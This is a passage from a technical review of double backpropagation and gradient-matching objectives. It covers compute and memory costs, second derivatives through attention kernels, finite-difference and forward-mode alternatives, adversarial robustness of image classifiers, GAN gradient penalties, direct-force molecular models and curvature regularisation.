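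Training needs only the product of the table and the residual, which has one number per weight. Steps 4 and 5 compute this product by passing a vector through one layer at a time. Equivalently, one can hold the residual r fixed, compute the single number r · G, and differentiate it with respect to the weights. Tokui, Okuta and colleagues (2019), in *Chainer*, describe double backpropagation as automatic differentiation for a Hessian-vector product. The Hessian here covers inputs and weights together, and the product uses only the block of mixed input-weight derivatives.

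Chainer, a deep-learning framework that inspired PyTorch, supports double backpropagation by building the backward version of each operation from functions that have their own derivative rules. The process stops at step 4 if it reaches an operation whose backward version lacks such a rule, as happens with the fast attention routines in transformers.

### A one-neuron example

Let the network be a single neuron with output v g(wx), where g(z) = z², and let v = w = x = 1. The target slope is 1.

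In the forward pass, z = 1 and the output is 1. In the backward pass, g′(z) = 2z = 2, so the slope of the output with respect to x is v g′(wx) w = 2. The matching loss is (2 − 1)² = 1, and the residual is 2(2 − 1) = 2.

The slope depends on w in two ways:

derivative of the slope in w = v g′(wx) + v w x g″(wx) = 2 + 2 = 4

Multiplying by the residual gives 8. Half of this comes from step 4, because w multiplies the signal in the backward pass. The other half comes from step 5, because w also determines z, and g′(z) changes with z at rate g″(z) = 2. Writing the slope as 2vw²x confirms the result, since the loss is then (2w² − 1)², and its derivative at w = 1 is 2 × 1 × 4 = 8.

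If the neuron also had a bias b, making its output v g(wx + b), the derivative of the loss with respect to b at b = 0 would be 4. This derivative would come entirely from g″, since the bias does not appear in the backward pass.

### What changes with ReLU

For ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, g″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The term in the weight's derivative that depends on g″ is therefore zero away from the kink, and so is the bias's entire derivative.

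Suppose the same neuron uses ReLU instead of the square, with b = 0 and a target slope of 3. The neuron is on and its slope is vw = 1, so the matching loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is −4, which comes entirely from the backward pass, and the derivative with respect to b is 0.

Etmann shows that, in general, if a network uses ReLU or leaky ReLU and the extra term depends on the input gradient of a logit, that term's derivative with respect to every bias is exactly zero. Only the task loss can then train the biases. A term on the loss gradient can also train them, because the loss gradient depends on the probabilities, which depend on the biases. This is a practical reason to match the loss gradient, besides avoiding the irrelevant component of logit gradients described in the first section.

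Biases still affect slopes, because they help determine the inputs at which a unit switches on. In the example, with x = 1, the unit is on when b is above −1. As b falls below −1, the slope drops from 1 to 0 and the matching loss jumps from 4 to 9, but the derivative of the loss in b is zero on both sides of the jump. Changing a weight can also switch a unit and make the loss jump.

Etmann illustrated the jumps on a small ReLU network, with hidden layers of eight and five units, trained to reproduce a sine curve. He fixed the input and varied one weight and one bias. Between jumps, the slope of the output with respect to the input changed linearly with the weight and did not change with the bias.

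Jumps like these could make training unstable, since a tiny weight update could change the derivative abruptly. Etmann argues that training in batches softens them. Different inputs make a unit switch at different weight values, so averaging over a batch replaces one large jump with many small ones close together. With a batch of 256 points from the sine curve, the averaged penalty's derivative looked almost smooth as the weight varied. This is a toy example, but the argument does not depend on the network's size.

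Averaging over inputs does not restore the missing information. Suppose the ReLU neuron above, with v = w = 1 and a target slope of 3, receives many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. For b between −1 and 1, the unit is on for a share (1 + b)/2 of them, so the average matching loss is 9 − 2.5(1 + b), which falls as b rises. Backpropagation still returns a derivative of zero for b, because the derivative is zero for every input. Batching makes the loss surface smoother, but the computed gradient still omits the effect of moving the kinks. A smooth activation such as GELU avoids the problem, because its slope changes gradually and g″ is not zero.

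The half of the signal that still reaches the weights can be enough in practice, since Czarnecki and colleagues successfully fitted ReLU networks to test functions.

### Counting the operations

Multiplying by weight matrices or applying convolutions usually takes most of the time in a training step, so Etmann counts these operations. An ordinary training step needs 2L − 1 of them: L in the forward pass and L − 1 in the backward pass, which can stop at the first layer's weights without continuing to the input. A penalty on the loss gradient needs 4L − 1, because steps 1, 2 and 4 take L each and step 5 takes L − 1.

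For a deep network, a training step with double backpropagation takes about twice the computation of an ordinary step. This estimate leaves out activations, normalisation layers and memory traffic. On ImageNet, the measured time is about 2.5 times that of an ordinary step.

Etmann gives a higher count, 5L − 2, when the extra term uses another gradient, such as that of a single logit, because he then counts a separate backward pass for the task loss. Software can avoid this pass by adding the two terms and differentiating the sum. The derivatives of both terms then go through step 5 together, and the count stays at 4L − 1.

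Matching a teacher takes more computation than a penalty with a zero target, because training also has to compute T. A teacher of the same size adds a forward pass and a backward pass to the input, or 2L operations, which brings the step to about three times the computation of an ordinary one. The teacher's weights stay fixed, so its passes need no second differentiation. Training can also compute the targets once and store them, as Amin and colleagues did with Hessians. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, loss-gradient targets would take only about 0.6 gigabytes. Stored targets do not work directly if training crops or shifts the images at random, because each new version has its own target gradient.

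Double backpropagation also uses more memory. In an ordinary backward pass, the software can delete a layer's stored values as soon as the pass has used them, and Tokui and colleagues built Chainer to do this. In double backpropagation, the software must keep those values after step 2, because steps 4 and 5 need them again, along with the new values that step 2 produces at each layer. At its peak, memory therefore holds roughly two sets of values per layer instead of one.

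Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OMP*, describe a similar burden in training a robot controller. They started from a training objective that contains the network's derivative along one direction, computed with an additional forward computation instead of a backward pass. Differentiating through it still requires memory for the activations, their directional derivatives, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to those. They regard this as an obstacle to training large networks on standard hardware.

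### Full Jacobians and random projections

The full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, so steps 2, 4 and 5 each run C times if training handles the C outputs one after another. Etmann found that for piecewise-linear activations, step 5 needs to run only once, because the outputs' contributions add up to a single starting signal at the top of the network, which one pass carries down. This leaves two passes per output instead of three, which saves up to a third of the operations and uses about as much memory as a single double backpropagation. Software that records the backward passes of all the outputs at once and differentiates their sum also runs step 5 once, but its memory use grows with C.

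The following counts are for a network with 18 layers. An ordinary step takes 35 operations.

| Extra term in the loss | Operations | With 10 outputs | With 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2L − 1 | 35 | 35 |
| Loss gradient, or one random projection | 4L − 1 | 71 | 71 |
| Full Jacobian, step 5 run once | 2L − 1 + 2CL | 395 | 36,035 |
| Full Jacobian, each output separately | 2L − 1 + C(3L − 1) | 565 | 53,035 |

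Computing the full Jacobian multiplies the compute for a training step by about 11 to 16 with ten classes, and by more than 1,000 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Cutting that by a third would still leave it impractical, but the random projection from Sobolev training makes the regulariser practical. The projection's squared length, multiplied by the number of classes C, estimates the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

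*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports no loss of accuracy from penalising one projection instead of the full Jacobian when training on 2,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. It also reports slightly better results from penalising the Jacobian of the logits than that of the probabilities.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, analysed how noisy the estimate is. For example, if a network has two outputs with input gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), the squared size of its Jacobian is 9 + 1 = 10. Random weights of (1, 0) give an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, weights of (0, 1) give 2 × 1 = 2, and equal weights give 10. Over all directions, the estimates average 10, with a standard deviation of about 5.7.

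A single estimate is therefore rough, but it does not get much worse as the number of outputs grows. The exact formula for its variance shows that its standard deviation never exceeds about 1.4 times the true value. The standard deviation comes close to this limit when there are many outputs and all the rows of the Jacobian point the same way, and it is zero when the rows are perpendicular and equally long. Hoffman and colleagues add that errors partly cancel between the images of a batch, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(number of projections × batch size). With 100 images of similar Jacobian size and one projection each, the standard deviation is at most about 14% of the true value.

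They tested this on MNIST with a small convolutional network and batches of 100. Over five runs, training with one projection, three projections or the exact Jacobian gave nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian size. The penalty cut the size of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. On one GPU, training with a single projection took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. For ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 the factor was about 2, which agrees with the count of 71 operations against 35. The factor was probably lower on MNIST because fixed overheads take up much of each step in a small network.

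These comparisons with the exact method cover a zero target and ten classes. With 1,000 classes, one projection estimates the Jacobian's total size as accurately as with ten, but it constrains a much smaller share of the rows at each step.

### Second derivatives through attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, add a further difficulty. Their central operation is attention, which combines information across tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image). An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token and scores each query against each key. Softmax turns each query's scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted averages of the values. With N tokens there are N² scores for each of several heads, which run in parallel.

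Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes the scores through softmax, which is curved. Attention therefore has nonzero second derivatives, even in a transformer whose other layers use ReLU.

Plain automatic differentiation stores several tables of N² numbers per head, for the forward and backward passes and for the passes that differentiate them. In a layer with 12 heads and a batch of four texts of 8,192 tokens, one table at four bytes per number takes about 13 gigabytes. When *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) tested one attention layer of this shape on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, PyTorch ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens.

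Ordinary training avoids storing these tables by using FlashAttention, a GPU routine (or kernel) that saves one number per row of scores and recomputes small blocks of the table in the chip's fast memory when it needs them. However, its backward pass is hand-written and has no derivative rule, so step 4 cannot differentiate through it.

PyTorch users ran into this when the framework adopted such kernels. In a forum thread, *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a user reports that a transformer whose loss contained the model's own derivative trained in PyTorch 1.13.0 but failed with an error in 2.1.0. In another thread, *RuntimeError*, a user reports the same failure with the FlashAttention kernel when computing Hessian-vector products for a GPT model. The limitation remains in 2026. Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026) state in *GradMem* that FlashAttention and the fast kernels in PyTorch's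 built-in attention function do not support the higher-order derivatives their method needs.

The simplest remedy is to write attention with ordinary matrix multiplications and a softmax, as a reply in the first thread suggests. Users can also select a plain implementation within PyTorch's built-in function. JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, can likewise differentiate attention any number of times if the code consists of basic operations, but a fused kernel needs its own second-derivative rule. The plain version has to store the tables of N² numbers again.

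Kuratov and colleagues measured how much a better implementation of double backpropagation saves. GradMem trains a language model to store a text in a few memory vectors by running gradient descent on those vectors, so training has to differentiate through the descent steps. The gradients are with respect to the memory vectors rather than an image or a text, but the operation inside the attention layers is the same as in gradient matching. They used GPT-2 (124 million weights) with a batch of 16 on an A100 GPU. At 1,024 tokens, their custom code cut the backward computation from about 1,000 to about 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to about 30 gigabytes.

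They compared plain attention with three faster versions:

- PyTorch's fast kernel for the forward pass, with a backward pass written out in basic operations so that PyTorch can differentiate it. This was the fastest on long texts.
- Hand-derived formulas for all the passes, in plain PyTorch. This used by far the least memory.
- Fast kernels for the forward and backward passes, with a hand-derived formula for the second derivatives. This came second on both time and memory.

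The version that saves time may therefore not be the one that saves memory. Plain attention was the most practical choice on short texts.

Even this custom code runs out of memory on longer sequences, at 16,384 tokens in the comparison by Givans and colleagues. Their kernel, FlashBoB, extends FlashAttention's approach to cover second derivatives. Some of the derivatives are sums along the rows of the score table, and others are sums down its columns. Differentiating softmax a second time also introduces two new numbers per row, one of which seems to depend on the other. Computing everything in order would take four sweeps over the table.

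Givans and colleagues noticed that both numbers enter the later formulas as multipliers of quantities that the kernel can compute without them. One sweep can therefore collect partial sums for a row and correct them at the end, when the two numbers are known. A second sweep handles the columns. Between the sweeps the kernel saves only two numbers per row. An earlier kernel, FlashBack, does the whole computation in a single sweep, but several threads have to write to the same memory locations and wait for one another.

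FlashBoB, whose code is public, computed exact second derivatives for a single attention layer at 262,144 tokens and was up to 9.4 times as fast as FlashBack. In complete training steps on ten language models, it was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory, and it handled texts two to eight times as long. In a longer test with an optimiser that uses second derivatives, it cut both training time and peak memory by a factor of 2.2. The gain was smaller, 1.22 to 1.70 times, against a baseline that differed only in the second-derivative kernel. The computation still grows with the square of the text's length because the kernel computes the whole table, even though it doesn't store it.

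Attention is a smaller obstacle for image classifiers, which provide most of the evidence on gradient matching. A transformer that splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 patches has 196 patches, so each head's attention table has about 38,000 entries, compared with more than a million at 1,024 tokens. Plain attention is probably adequate at that size, and the main overhead is then the extra passes.

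## Can the second backward pass be avoided?

Double backpropagation gives the exact weight update, but it stores about twice as many values as ordinary training and fails on fast kernels that lack a second-derivative rule. Some alternatives estimate the input gradient from the loss at nearby inputs or compute a derivative during the forward pass. Another trains the network to output the derivative as a separate quantity, which is then no longer guaranteed to be the derivative of the function.

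### Finite differences and the choice of step

Let ℓ be the loss, d a direction of length 1 and h a small step. The Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(x + hd) = ℓ(x) + h d · ∇ℓ(x) + ½h²c + …

where c is the second derivative of the loss along d. Subtracting ℓ(x) and dividing by h leaves

(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h ≈ d · ∇ℓ(x) + ½hc

The left side needs only two evaluations of the loss, and ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it with respect to the weights. The truncation error, ½hc, shrinks with the step size h.

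Rounding error limits how small h can be. A computer stores the loss with a relative error of up to u, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. The two losses are nearly equal, so their difference may be wrong by 2uℓ, which becomes 2uℓ/h after dividing by h. The sum of this error and the truncation error is smallest at h = 2√(uℓ/c). With ℓ = c = 1, the best step is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format bfloat16 it is about 0.12, and so is the error. A deep network rounds at every layer, so the safe step is usually larger than this formula suggests.

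Too small a step lowered the success rate of Fang and colleagues' robot controller. They replaced the exact directional derivative in their objective with a central difference, which evaluates the network on both sides of the point and has a truncation error proportional to the square of the step size. Over 37 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 82.3% with the exact derivative, 80.8% with a step of 0.005, 80.4% with 0.01, and 75.3% with 0.0001. The central difference cut GPU memory from 26.7 to 19.2 gigabytes on their most demanding task. It also did slightly better than the exact derivative when the controller planned longer sequences of actions, 78.2% against 76.6%.

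### Turning a difference into a gradient penalty

A finite difference measures the slope in one direction, while a gradient penalty needs the length of the whole gradient. The slope along the gradient's own direction equals that length. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, used this to penalise the squared gradient in four steps:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the input gradient g.
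2. Divide g by its length to get d, and treat d as a constant from then on.
3. Compute the loss at x + hd.
4. Add λ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)² to the task loss and run ordinary backpropagation.

Treating d as a constant adds no error beyond that of the finite difference. With d fixed, the derivative of (d · g)² is 2(d · g)(d · ∂g). Since d = g/|g|, d · g = |g|, and the derivative equals 2g · ∂g, which is the derivative of |g|².

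The same trick works with a target gradient T if d points along the residual g − T and the penalty is the squared gap between the finite difference and d · T. For the squaring neuron in the previous section, with slope 2 and target slope 1, a step of 0.01 gives an estimated slope of 2.01. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the weight is then 8.12, compared with exactly 8 from double backpropagation.

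In ReLU networks, finite differences also recover gradient information that double backpropagation misses. For the earlier ReLU neuron, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, double backpropagation gave a derivative of zero with respect to the bias b. The finite-difference slope depends on b whenever the step crosses the kink, and the derivative averaged over the inputs is −2.5, which is correct. But with h = 0.01, the step crosses the kink for only one input in 200, and each of those inputs contributes about −500, so a small batch gives a very noisy estimate.

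Finite differences do not reduce the arithmetic. By Etmann's count, a network of L layers needs 5L − 2 operations, against 4L − 1 for double backpropagation. The advantage is that every pass is an ordinary one, so fast kernels work and the software can free memory as usual. Finlay and Oberman found their finite-difference method about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The gain depends on the software, since Hoffman and colleagues found that double backpropagation only doubled training time on CIFAR-10, while the finite-difference version took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

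### Robust ImageNet models in 33 hours

Finlay and Oberman motivated the penalty with a bound on how far an attacker must move an image to change the network's decision. The bound uses the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class. No change of size ε can flip the decision if this gap exceeds ε times the size of the gap's gradient plus ω(ε), where ω(ε) is the largest error of a linear approximation to the gap over steps of size up to ε. A small gradient is therefore not enough, because the gap must also be large and the function nearly linear nearby. In practice the bound is only a heuristic, because they estimate ω from samples.

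They argue that finite differences encourage near-linearity, because the truncation error is part of the penalty and training reduces it too. On CIFAR-10, their estimate of ω(0.5) fell from 1.80 to 0.02 with the stronger penalty. They did not report ω(0.5) for a network trained with the exact penalty, so the drop may come mostly from the smaller gradients.

For CIFAR-10 they trained a 34-layer ResNeXt on one GPU, with h = 0.01. Since the attack limits the change to each colour value, they used the signs of the gradient as the direction, which penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. For ImageNet they trained a 50-layer ResNet on four consumer GPUs and penalised the gradient's squared Euclidean length. They ran four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, on 1,000 random images and kept the most successful attack for each image. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies, which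 count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack, 2/255 (%) | Under attack, 8/255 (%) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |
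| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| **ImageNet (top-5)** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.3 | 29.4 | 2.5 | 32.6 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 89.7 | 47.2 | 4.1 | 33.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the stronger penalty came within two points of the best adversarially trained network at 2/255, in less than half the training time. At 8/255 it was almost 13 points behind the network adversarially trained for that limit, though its clean accuracy was 7 points higher. The ImageNet models are robust only to small changes. At 8/255 the better one kept 4% of its top-5 accuracy. There is no adversarially trained ImageNet model to compare it with, because training one would have taken too long. The penalty added 61 to 67% to the ImageNet training time, somewhat more than the 50% stated in the paper.

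The penalty looked better against attacks that limit the total length of the change, though the adversarially trained network had trained against the other kind of attack. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example on CIFAR-10 was 0.81 with the stronger penalty, 0.74 with adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.12 for the ordinary network. On ImageNet the distance rose from 0.55 to 1.75.

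The result under the gradient-free attack makes severe gradient masking less likely. Finlay and Oberman also checked robustness with randomised smoothing, which certifies a prediction by a vote over many noisy copies of the image. This gave the penalised CIFAR-10 network a certified accuracy of 37% at a distance of 0.5. But the study predates AutoAttack, so the accuracies under attack are probably somewhat too high.

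### Carrying the derivative forward

Forward-mode differentiation computes the exact slope of every network output along an input direction v, with no step size or truncation error. It sends v through the network alongside the input. At each layer, software computes the layer's output h and δh, the rate at which h changes as the input moves along v. At the final layer, δh contains the slopes of the network's outputs.

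Evaluating a derivative this way takes little memory, because software can discard each layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them, as described in the 2026 paper *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation*. The paper applies the method to networks that certify a controller's safety. In training, backpropagation needs both h and δh at every layer, so the stored activations double, as Fang and colleagues derive. Training this way also takes about as many operations as double backpropagation, 4L − 2 against 4L − 1.

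A larger limitation of forward mode is that each pass gives the derivative along only one input direction. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, that is a single number, while one backward pass gives all 3,072 entries of the loss gradient with respect to the image. If the direction is random, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, the square of that number equals the gradient's squared length on average, but its standard deviation for one image is 1.4 times the true value. Forward mode therefore suits objectives that fix the direction in advance, such as matching a dynamical system's Jacobian along its motion or making a classifier insensitive to a small rotation.

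Forward mode doesn't remove the software problem either. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) reports that PyTorch's forward-mode operator does not work with FSDP, which splits a model's weights across GPUs. It describes a custom attention kernel and rewritten layers that pass along both the output and its directional derivative. *Causal-rCM* (2026) still uses this layer-by-layer design.

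*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) avoids choosing a direction by carrying the full Jacobian forward. Each layer multiplies the Jacobian accumulated so far by its own weights and activation slopes, and the loss penalises the squared size of the result at every layer. The activations are degree-three polynomials with learned coefficients. The overhead grows with the number of inputs, because the accumulated Jacobian has one column per input. For MNIST, training must store 784 extra columns at every layer for the backward pass. The paper acknowledges this growth in one place but wrongly states in another that the cost matches an ordinary forward pass. The main text reports no timings or memory use.

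The tests are also small. The MNIST networks have two hidden layers, with at most 512 and 256 units. In the largest ReLU network, the penalty cut the 99th percentile of the input-gradient size from 3.63 to 1.68, while accuracy fell from 97.97% to 97.24%. The comparison with an ordinary input-gradient penalty is not very informative, because that penalty left the gradients almost unchanged and was probably too weak. A second test predicted ratings of Yelp reviews from fixed word vectors. On CIFAR-10, a model with about 294,000 trainable weights gained 1.04 points of robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. None of these tests shows that the method scales to large networks with many inputs.

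### Random noise in large image and video generators

Generative adversarial networks train a generator against a discriminator, which learns to tell real samples from generated ones. The R1 penalty, the squared length of the discriminator's input gradient on real samples, helps keep this training stable. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, needed it to train a generator and a discriminator with 8 billion weights each. The generator produces an image or a two-second video in one step.

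Four training tools ruled out double backpropagation: FSDP, FlashAttention, Nvidia's fused operators, and gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding values and recomputing them later. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the discriminator's output D on a real sample with its output on the same sample plus Gaussian noise ξ, and penalised

(D(x) − D(x + ξ))²

For noise of variance s² per entry, a Taylor expansion shows that the squared difference between D at the noisy and clean inputs averages s²|∇D|² plus terms of order s⁴, much as in distillation under input noise. The approximation takes one extra ordinary forward pass and one extra ordinary backward pass. It needs no input gradient, because the noise sets the direction of the finite difference.

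For a single sample, the estimate is as rough as with a random forward-mode direction, but averaged over the 9,062 images in each of their batches, its standard deviation is only about 1.5% of the true value if the gradients have similar sizes. Enlarging the batch does not remove the terms of order s⁴, which include the discriminator's curvature. These terms may be large because the noise moves every input entry. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an input with 10,000 entries a distance of about 10.

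Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plain blocks of colour. With it, training stayed stable. This is good evidence that a discriminator of this size needs a penalty of this kind, but Lin and colleagues had no exact R1 run for comparison, so it is unclear how closely the approximation reproduces R1. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses the same approximation on both real and generated samples.

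If most of the discriminator is frozen, the exact penalty can be computed without differentiating through any backward kernel. *AgentGarten* (2026) does this with a discriminator made of a frozen, pre-trained network and a small trainable head. Training needs no derivatives with respect to the frozen weights, and the head's update is also exact. But when Lin and colleagues froze the pre-trained part of their own discriminator, the generated images had visible artefacts, so they trained all of it.

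### Predicting the derivative as a separate output

In machine-learned force fields, the network can output the forces alongside the energy instead of computing them as derivatives of the energy. Training then fits the true forces by ordinary regression. According to *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024), computing forces as derivatives typically makes a model two to three times slower to run and three times slower to train.

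Fitting the forces directly no longer constrains the slope of the predicted energy, and the forces need not be the slope of any energy. For example, a force of (−y, x) at the point (x, y) pushes a particle around in circles, and on each trip round a circle of radius 1 the particle gains 2π units of energy even though it ends where it started. Adding 1% of this force to an ordinary spring force would barely change the average force error, but the particle would still gain about 0.06 units on each trip.

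Forces that are the gradient of an energy have a symmetric Jacobian, so Bigi and colleagues used the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian to measure how non-conservative predicted forces are. For four direct-force models on liquid water, this part made up between 0.4% and 3.2% of the whole Jacobian. Between distant atoms its share was close to 100%, so the error is relatively largest for slow, collective motion.

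They then trained the same architecture in both forms on liquid water. The direct version's force error was 28% higher, and its energy error was 1.42 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom instead of 0.55. In simulations, several things went wrong:

- At constant energy, the direct model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond. ORB, a general-purpose direct model that had not trained on this dataset, heated it ten times faster.
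- A thermostat acting on each atom could hold the average temperature, but only if it interfered strongly with the motion. The strongest setting cut diffusion by a factor of about five, which cancelled the speed advantage.
- A gentler thermostat that rescales all the velocities together kept the average within 1% of the target, but the oxygen atoms were 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold. With ORB, oxygen was 70 degrees too cold.
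- When searching for the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms, the least accurate direct model failed outright. More accurate ones reached a stable arrangement, but the leftover force fluctuated so much under one standard algorithm that it was hard to tell when to stop.

Training can't easily make directly predicted forces conserve energy, because a penalty on the antisymmetric part of their Jacobian requires computing the Jacobian, which takes up to 3N evaluations for N atoms. Bigi and colleagues recommend a model that provides both direct forces and forces derived from its energy output. They first train it on direct forces, which is fast, and then fine-tune the energy output so that its derivative gives the forces. In simulations, they use the direct forces for most steps and correct them with the energy derivative every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of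 a fully energy-conserving simulation, and their method ran only about 20% slower than direct forces alone.

More accurate models reduce the problem. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses separate networks for energies and forces, cites analyses in which direct-force models were accurate enough to remain usable in simulations. The latest comparison, *MatCalc* (2026), found that they did worse on properties that depend on how forces change as atoms move. Two direct-force models predicted the resting structures of materials as accurately as three energy-conserving ones trained on the same data, but their errors in stiffness were two to three times as large. For thermal conductivity, the direct version of ORB had six times the error of the conserving version.

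The table compares the methods for a network of L layers, with the operation count for 18 layers in brackets. One set of stored values is the amount ordinary training keeps.

| Method | Operations per step | Stored values | Error and lost guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | 4L − 1 (71) | About two sets | Exact, but misses the effect of moving ReLU kinks |
| Finite difference along the gradient | 5L − 2 (88) | Two sets, or one if the two inputs run in turn | Truncation error grows with h, rounding error with 1/h |
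| Forward mode, one direction | 4L − 2 (70) | Two sets | Exact along that direction, no constraint on the others |
| Forward mode, full Jacobian, 3,072 inputs | Over 100,000 for 18 layers | About 3,000 sets | Exact |
| Noise penalty (approximated R1) | 4L − 2 (70) | Two sets, or one if the two inputs run in turn | Random error of 1.4 times the true value per sample, plus curvature terms |
| Derivative as a separate output | 2L − 1 (35) | One set | Ordinary prediction error, and the output need not be the derivative of any function |

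## Do these objectives make a network smoother?

Gradient matching makes a network about as smooth as its target, and targets can be steep. The answer also depends on the meaning of "smooth", which researchers use for three different properties:

- The input gradient is small at the training points. A gradient-norm penalty acts on this.
- The curvature around the training points is small, so the gradient hardly changes as the input moves. Curvature regularisation and local linearity regularisation act on this.
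- The slope stays below a fixed number at every possible input. The smallest such number is the network's Lipschitz constant. No penalty at the training points can guarantee a low one, but some architectures can.

A function can have one property without the others. The straight line 1000x has no curvature but is very steep. The function |x| is never steeper than 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

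### A steep teacher makes a steep student

A matching term pulls the student's slope towards the teacher's even when the labels fit a different slope, as in the linear example of the first section. If the labels follow x, the teacher has learned 30x and λ = 1, the matching term raises the student's slope from 1 to 15.5.

Ordinary image classifiers have much larger input gradients than adversarially trained ones. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for several networks on 10,000 ImageNet images, summing the absolute values of its entries. The average was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B, a transformer that classifies images, and 37 for an adversarially trained one. A student that closely matched the ordinary network's gradients would therefore have gradients about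 100 times as large as those of a student that matched the robust network's.

A target gradient that varies quickly also requires the student to have high curvature. If two training inputs are 0.1 apart and the target slopes there are 5 and −5, a student that matches them must change slope by 10 over that distance, so its curvature must reach at least 100 in magnitude somewhere in between. If both target slopes are 5, a straight line matches them. Matching therefore smooths a network only if the target gradient is small or varies slowly, and even then only as far as the training points constrain the network.

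### Nothing between the points

Like a matching term, a gradient-norm penalty does not directly constrain a network between the training points. For example, the function cos(2πx/0.1) has value 1 and slope 0 at both x = 0 and x = 0.1. If those are the training inputs and both labels are 1, the task loss and the gradient-norm penalty are both zero. But the function falls to −1 at x = 0.05, and its slope reaches −63 on the way down.

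Something similar happens in real classifiers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 withstood a 10-step PGD attack on about 25 images, or 0.25% of those tested. Its average gradient on those images was 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack still fooled the network on all of those 25 or so images, so its apparent robustness was probably due to gradient masking.

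Finlay and Oberman point out that ReLU networks are especially prone to this because the gradient can be small at the image and much larger just past the nearest kink.

### Adding curvature to the bound

The Taylor expansion turns this into a bound. Let ℓ be the loss, and move away from x in a straight line. At the start, the loss rises at a rate of at most |∇ℓ(x)|, the length of the gradient. Let C be the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction within distance r of x. After a distance t, the rate is then at most |∇ℓ(x)| + Ct. Adding this up from t = 0 to t = r gives, for any change Δ of length r,

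ℓ(x + Δ) − ℓ(x) ≤ r|∇ℓ(x)| + ½Cr²

With a gradient of length 0.5, a curvature of 20 and r = 0.1, the gradient term is 0.05 and the curvature term is 0.10. A gradient-norm penalty acts only on the gradient term, so even if it reduced the gradient to zero, two thirds of the possible rise would remain. The curvature term is the larger one at any distance beyond 2|∇ℓ(x)|/C, which is 0.05 here, and this distance gets shorter as the penalty shrinks the gradient.

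One can also turn the bound around and ask how far an attacker has to move the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, did this for two classes, assuming that the loss is quadratic near x. If the loss must rise by c before the decision flips, the attacker has to move at least

(|∇ℓ|/C) (√(1 + 2Cc/|∇ℓ|²) − 1)

For c = 0.5 and the gradient and curvature above, this distance is 0.2, compared with 1.0 if the curvature were zero.

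### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, and estimated the curvature of its loss in all 3,072 input directions at 100 test images. Fine-tuning had sharply reduced the curvature.

Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a single-step attack and 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. A narrow gap is expected when the loss surface is nearly straight, because one step then does almost as much damage as twenty.

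Low curvature could still have been a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. To find out, they trained for low curvature directly, with a regulariser called CURE:

1. Compute the loss gradient at x, keep only the signs of its entries, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction z.
2. Compute the loss gradient again at x + hz, where h is a small step.
3. Add λ|∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)|² to the task loss.

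This form of gradient matching uses the network's own gradient a short distance away as its target. The gradient can be large, as long as it stays the same over that distance.

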